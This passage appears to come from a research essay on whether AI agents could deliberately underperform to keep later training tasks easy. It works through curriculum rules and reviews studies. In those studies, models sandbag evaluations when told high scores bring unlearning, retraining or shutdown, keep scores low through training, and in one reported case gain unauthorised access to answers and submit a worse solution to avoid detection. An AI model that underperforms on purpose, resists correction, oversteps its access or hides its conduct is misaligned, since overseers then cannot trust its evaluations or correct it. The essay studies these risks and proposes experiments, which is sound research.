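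It is unclear whether trained models have anything like people's reluctance to deceive. Rauba and colleagues cite several studies in which models deceived people or pursued goals of their own. In one, by Lynch and colleagues (2025), models avoided harmful behaviour only when they faced neither a conflict between goals nor a threat to themselves. These studies show that models' honesty has limits, but their scenarios differ greatly from a routine forecast about a software bug. Training can also strengthen or weaken honesty. If understating a forecast brought more reward in every episode, reinforcement learning would tend to gradually reduce whatever reluctance the model started with.

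An experimenter could test agents with the design that Rankin, Schwartz and Young used with people. One group of agents would state their chance of success, and another would propose their own target, with the same payoffs for both groups. If the agents, like the people in the study, built in less slack when they had to make a factual claim, they would have at least a working substitute for people's reluctance to lie. Repeating the comparison after each stage of training would show how long the effect lasts.

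### The conditions compared

| Condition in the human cases | In ordinary training | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The standard rises after good results | Holds | The group's average rises, but subtracting it doesn't change which behaviour training favours |
| The principal can't promise to leave standards alone | Holds | It has no effect while each episode earns its own reward |
| Good results now reduce later pay | Fails | An episode's reward depends only on that episode |
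| The forecast sets the target | Depends on the design | Slack pays only if the developer rewards the agent for beating its forecast |
| Work is unpleasant | Depends on the design | Penalties on length or tool calls act like a dislike of work |
| The worker knows more than the principal | Mostly fails | The developer can rerun the agent and compare it with other copies |
| The forecaster controls the result | Depends on the design | It does in live runs but not in recorded ones |
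| Pay for the forecast also affects the work | Depends on the design | Each reward can train a separate part of the output, though the weights remain shared |
| The worker understands the incentive | Fails | Training can reinforce a profitable habit without a plan, or miss one the model never tries |
| Reluctance to lie limits slack | Depends on the design | Training can strengthen or weaken honesty, which doesn't prevent deliberate failure in any case |

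## AI agents that could gain from lower future targets

An agent can gain from holding back only if its current result affects a later reward and its training or existing goals give that reward weight. Ordinary training gives later rewards no weight, because it rewards each episode for its own result. A developer can change this by grading many rounds of work as one episode, or by keeping the copies of an agent that score best over a long period. Otherwise, the agent must already have goals that extend beyond the current episode.

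### Training tasks that get harder as the agent improves

Many developers match the difficulty of training tasks to the agent's success rate, because in group-based training an agent learns nothing from a task on which every attempt earns the same reward. If an agent makes eight attempts at a task, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 99% when it succeeds half the time, but only 34% when it succeeds 95% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, puts the most useful success rates at roughly 30–70%.

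The adjustment often follows an explicit rule. The rule in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) raises the difficulty by a fixed step when a batch's average reward passes an upper threshold, and lowers it when the average falls below a lower one. In *RLAnything* (2026), a language model rewrites tasks whose success rate has left a set range. The system keeps a harder version only if the agent's success rate on it is lower than on the original but not below the range. The curriculum in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for a success rate of about 50% and temporarily drops any environment in which the agent has had no success for five training steps.

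All of these rules make work harder after good results. To see whether an agent could gain by holding back, suppose it succeeds on 90% of easy tasks, 60% of medium ones and 50% of hard ones when it tries its hardest. One developer moves the agent up a level whenever it succeeds more than 70% of the time. An agent that always tries moves up to medium tasks and stays there, while one that fails on purpose just often enough to stay at 70% keeps getting easy tasks. Another developer adjusts the difficulty until the success rate is 50%. An agent that always tries ends up with hard tasks, while one that tries on only five of every nine easy tasks keeps getting easy ones.

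| Rule | Agent | Success rate | Correctness reward only | Correctness and Brier, L = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move up above 70% | Always tries | 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Move up above 70% | Holds back | 70% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Keep success at 50% | Always tries | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Keep success at 50% | Holds back | 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 |

*Average reward per task once the difficulty has settled. The agent that holds back forecasts 0.9 when it tries and 0 when it plans to fail.*

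Under the 70% rule, if only correctness is rewarded, an agent that holds back earns 0.2 less in the first round and 0.1 more in each later round, so its total reward is higher from the fourth round onwards. Under the 50% rule, holding back gains nothing, because the developer changes the difficulty until half the attempts succeed whether or not the agent holds back. Adding the forecast reward makes holding back worthwhile under the 50% rule too. An agent that holds back succeeds as often as one that doesn't, but it can forecast more accurately because it knows in advance which tasks it will fail.

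Ordinary training doesn't reinforce holding back, because it doesn't reward an attempt for keeping later tasks easy. To hold back, the model would need information about the rule that sets their difficulty and an existing tendency to seek easier tasks.

### Grading a long stretch of work as one episode

Developers have good reasons to reward long-run results. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes training an agent to order stock for a business over 90 days. When the training rewarded single morning decisions about buying onions, the agent's reward rose but the business's net value over the 90 days fell. Orders affected each other through shared deliveries, spoilage and working capital, and in early versions up to 306 cases a quarter were refused at the storage dock. Grading each run through to the last day lets training account for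 these later effects.

If a developer graded an agent on both years of the worker's two-year example together, the grade would also reflect the rising target. Training would then favour holding back, which is worth 22, over hard work, which is worth 20.

That result depends on extra work being penalised. Without a penalty, both strategies earn 24, because each extra unit in the first year adds 1 to that year's pay and takes 1 from the next year's. A penalty for using tokens or tool calls would make holding back the better strategy. The developer can avoid the problem without shortening the episode by fixing all the targets at the start.

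### Training that rewards the future by accident

A developer can also unintentionally make later rewards count. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that change their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks could raise its score by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden if the system would not learn to act on it, however long it trained. Whether an incentive is hidden depends on the learning method as well as the rewards.

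In their main test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. It earns these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, much as a worker who holds back loses some pay now but gets an easier target later. An agent averages a reward of 0 if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to maximise only the current reward, so they wanted the agent to defect.

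Ordinary training almost always produced defection, but large populations often learned to cooperate when population-based training was added. This method runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of the highest-scoring ones. Cooperation spread because agents that had recently cooperated scored better and were copied, even though each agent's own training still optimized only the current reward.

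Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a forecasting task. A system predicted two random quantities, and a deliberately bad prediction of one made the other easier to predict at the next step. Systems trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this, but those trained with population-based training with many copies often did.

Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward from each action, sometimes led to cooperation without any selection between agents. An agent tends to repeat its last move, so it mostly cooperated just after it had already cooperated, when rewards are higher. It therefore overestimated the reward from cooperating, and in three of five runs it went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. Group-based training of language models should avoid this mistake because it compares a deliberate failure with other attempts at the same task.

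Selection is a more realistic risk. Suppose a developer trains ten copies of an agent, each with its own adaptive curriculum, and keeps the copy with the highest average reward. Under the 70% rule above, a copy that had drifted into holding back would average 0.70 and be chosen over an honest copy averaging 0.60. The developer can remove this advantage by comparing the copies on a fixed set of tasks.

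As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose rotating agents among copies of the environment, so that one agent's sacrifice benefits whichever agent comes next. In most cases, rotation reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, but cooperation still reached 20% with ten agents and selection after every step. Rotation did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training improved accuracy but also made readers' interests drift further and faster.

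### Agents whose future depends on their record

Some AI personal assistants now keep the same account, memory and stream of work for a long time. If a user gives such an agent more tasks after a productive week, or replaces it after a bad one, its results affect what happens to it later. But holding back can be reinforced only if a developer uses those results for training. The agent's notes may show that good work brings more work, but this gives it a reason to hold back only if the model already prefers a lighter load.

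Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, proposes giving agents a stake in their own future on purpose. A program would record each agent's checked results and use them to set its computing budget and its permissions. Su models an agent that chooses between high and low effort, earns a bonus w for each success that passes a check, and loses all future bonuses after a failure. Write s for the strength of the checks, and δ for the weight the agent puts on the next period relative to this one. Su's theorem says that the agent works hard if δ is at least

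(Δc − wsΔp)/(wsp − c),

where p and c are the chance of success and the cost at low effort, and Δp and Δc are what high effort adds to them. The top line is what the agent gains by slacking once, and the bottom line is what it earns in one period of slacking.

For example, suppose the bonus is 10 and the principal checks every result. Low effort costs nothing and succeeds 50% of the time, while high effort costs 4 and succeeds 80% of the time. The formula gives a threshold of 0.2. However, the proof assumes that low effort always ends the bonuses and high effort always preserves them. If the bonuses end only after an actual failure, as in the contract, the agent needs a weight of at least 0.5.

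In this model, success brings an agent more resources and never raises its target, so an agent that values its future has a reason to work hard. If success raised the target, the same concern for the future would be a reason to hold back. The worker in the two-year example held back if she gave next year's pay more than half the weight of this year's. An agent with a weight of 0.6 would work hard under Su's contract and hold back under the worker's.

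Su tested part of the proposal on 60 tasks with answers that a program could check, such as finding a free slot in several calendars. Su used a smaller DeepSeek model and a larger Kimi model, and ran every task under four conditions, for 240 runs in all. In half the runs, Su told the agent in its instructions that its bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. When the smaller model did all the work, it succeeded on 90.0% of tasks without this message and 86.7% with it, a difference of two tasks that could easily be chance (p = 0.62). When the more valuable tasks went to the larger model and the agent could retry after a failure, it succeeded on every task with or without the message.

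This is only weak evidence that models don't value continued employment. Agents succeeded at or near 100% of the time from the start on three of the four kinds of task, so only the 15 scheduling tasks left much room for a difference. The message was only text, and the tasks were short and self-contained, so no agent had a record to protect. Su acknowledges most of these limits, and also that each condition ran only once and that the experiment tested wording and computing resources, not the full system.

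Su also simulated long-lived agents, but the simulation's formulas determined how they responded to incentives. Even there, removing the value of continued service changed the return on computing costs by only 0.1%, because the other incentives were already strong enough.

Su warns that an agent that gains from staying in use also has a reason to protect its position. The principal can remove that reason by resetting the agent's memory and record. A reset would also remove any reason to underperform to get an easier target, but it would give the agent less reason to build a good record.

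### Models told that a high score will count against them

Some models score lower when they learn that a high score would have unwelcome consequences. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson gave models a maths test and a file stating that any model scoring above 50% would have abilities removed through unlearning instead of being deployed. DeepSeek R1 deliberately underperformed in 60.5% of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 31.6%.

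Aditya and Gerson concluded that confusion about whether the user wanted a low score explained nearly all of this behaviour, though it looks like self-preservation. R1's written reasoning often showed this confusion. When they rewrote the material to make clear that the user was not asking for a low score, the rates fell to 4.2% for R1 and 0% for o3.

I think that conclusion is too strong for R1 as well as for o3. R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs when an added sentence asked for its maximum ability, and in many of those runs it acknowledged the sentence and then aimed for a score that would get it deployed. In the comments on *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a co-author called the evidence about o3 "far from conclusive", and a critic pointed out that stopping o3 completely took a lot of counterinstruction. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on the same problem, argues that in general behaviour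 alone can't establish a bad motive.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on virology questions and left files about the purpose of the test where the models could find them. According to the files, a high score would lead to retraining or shutdown. A judge model classified 17.9% of responses as deliberate underperformance meant to influence training when the files contained the least information, and 23.3% when they contained the most. There were 20 trials per model in each condition, so the difference could be due to chance. Many models reasoned about the consequences and then answered normally.

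Jang and colleagues also put the information in the models' instructions. The most detailed version included a strategy for underperforming, and one model's accuracy fell by about 58 percentage points. When given the least information, models mostly answered honestly, refused, or gave wrong answers because they thought the right ones could be harmful. A model can therefore score low out of caution about the subject, without any concern for its own future.

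A model also has to believe the consequences are real. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) instructed Kimi K2.6 to pursue a goal and hide it from its developers. They then gave it data-analysis questions with a note that high scores would count as a sign of dangerous ability. It underperformed on 43% of the questions, and when it answered properly, it often doubted the note. After they trained it on documents that made the note credible, it underperformed on 96%. Without the note, it never underperformed, before or after this training.

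The motive in that experiment came from the instructions. Haroen and colleagues had first tested 13 open-weight models without such instructions and found none that hid their aims from evaluators, but they used only simple scenarios that the models could recognise as tests.

### Underperformance that training removes or reinforces

The models in these tests lowered their scores because of something they had read, and they received no reward for it. Training for correctness should make such behaviour rarer, because a model gets more reward when it tries. When Jang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had told to underperform on programming tasks, it recovered its full performance within 100 training steps.

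Jang and colleagues first trained one copy to underperform, and it then kept its scores low for more than 500 training steps. It avoided good answers so consistently that training had few to reinforce, much like the models that answered only "Unknown". They created this lasting resistance deliberately and did not show that it can arise on its own.

However, training can make a model more responsive to what it thinks a grader will reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of o3 saved during a training run that targeted abilities and included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on documents describing opposite grader preferences, then gave the copies a coding task that forced a choice between finishing the work and keeping a promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when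 the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

A model like the late version might fail on purpose if it believed that the grader rewarded failure in the current episode. To underperform for the sake of a lower target later, it would have to accept a lower reward now. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that want a grader's approval for its own sake from models that want it in order to protect something else, for example to avoid modification, but their measurements don't show which kind a model is. A model of the second kind might give up a good score if the score itself threatened what it was protecting.

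Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos describes a case in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. The model underperformed strategically to avoid detection rather than to get an easier target.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have tested the ratchet effect directly in language-model agents. Rauba and colleagues apply the economics of hidden effort to strategic underperformance, but they rely on theory and other people's experiments. Su never raises an agent's target after a success. The tests with unwelcome consequences come closer, but those consequences are retraining or shutdown, which are much greater threats than a harder batch of work.

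Researchers could adapt Cardella and Depew's experiment with envelopes for AI agents. Agents would do two batches of tasks, and any agent that succeeded on more than 70% of the first batch would get a harder second one. The harder batch would have to be difficult enough that an agent would earn more in total by stopping at 70% on the first. A comparison group would get easy or hard second batches at random, so that nothing they did in the first batch could affect the difficulty of the second.

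Running the agents without further training would show whether they already try to avoid harder work. The experimenters could then train some copies with a separate reward for each batch and others with one combined reward for both batches. If Krueger and colleagues' results carry over to language models, only the copies with the combined reward should learn to stop at 70%.
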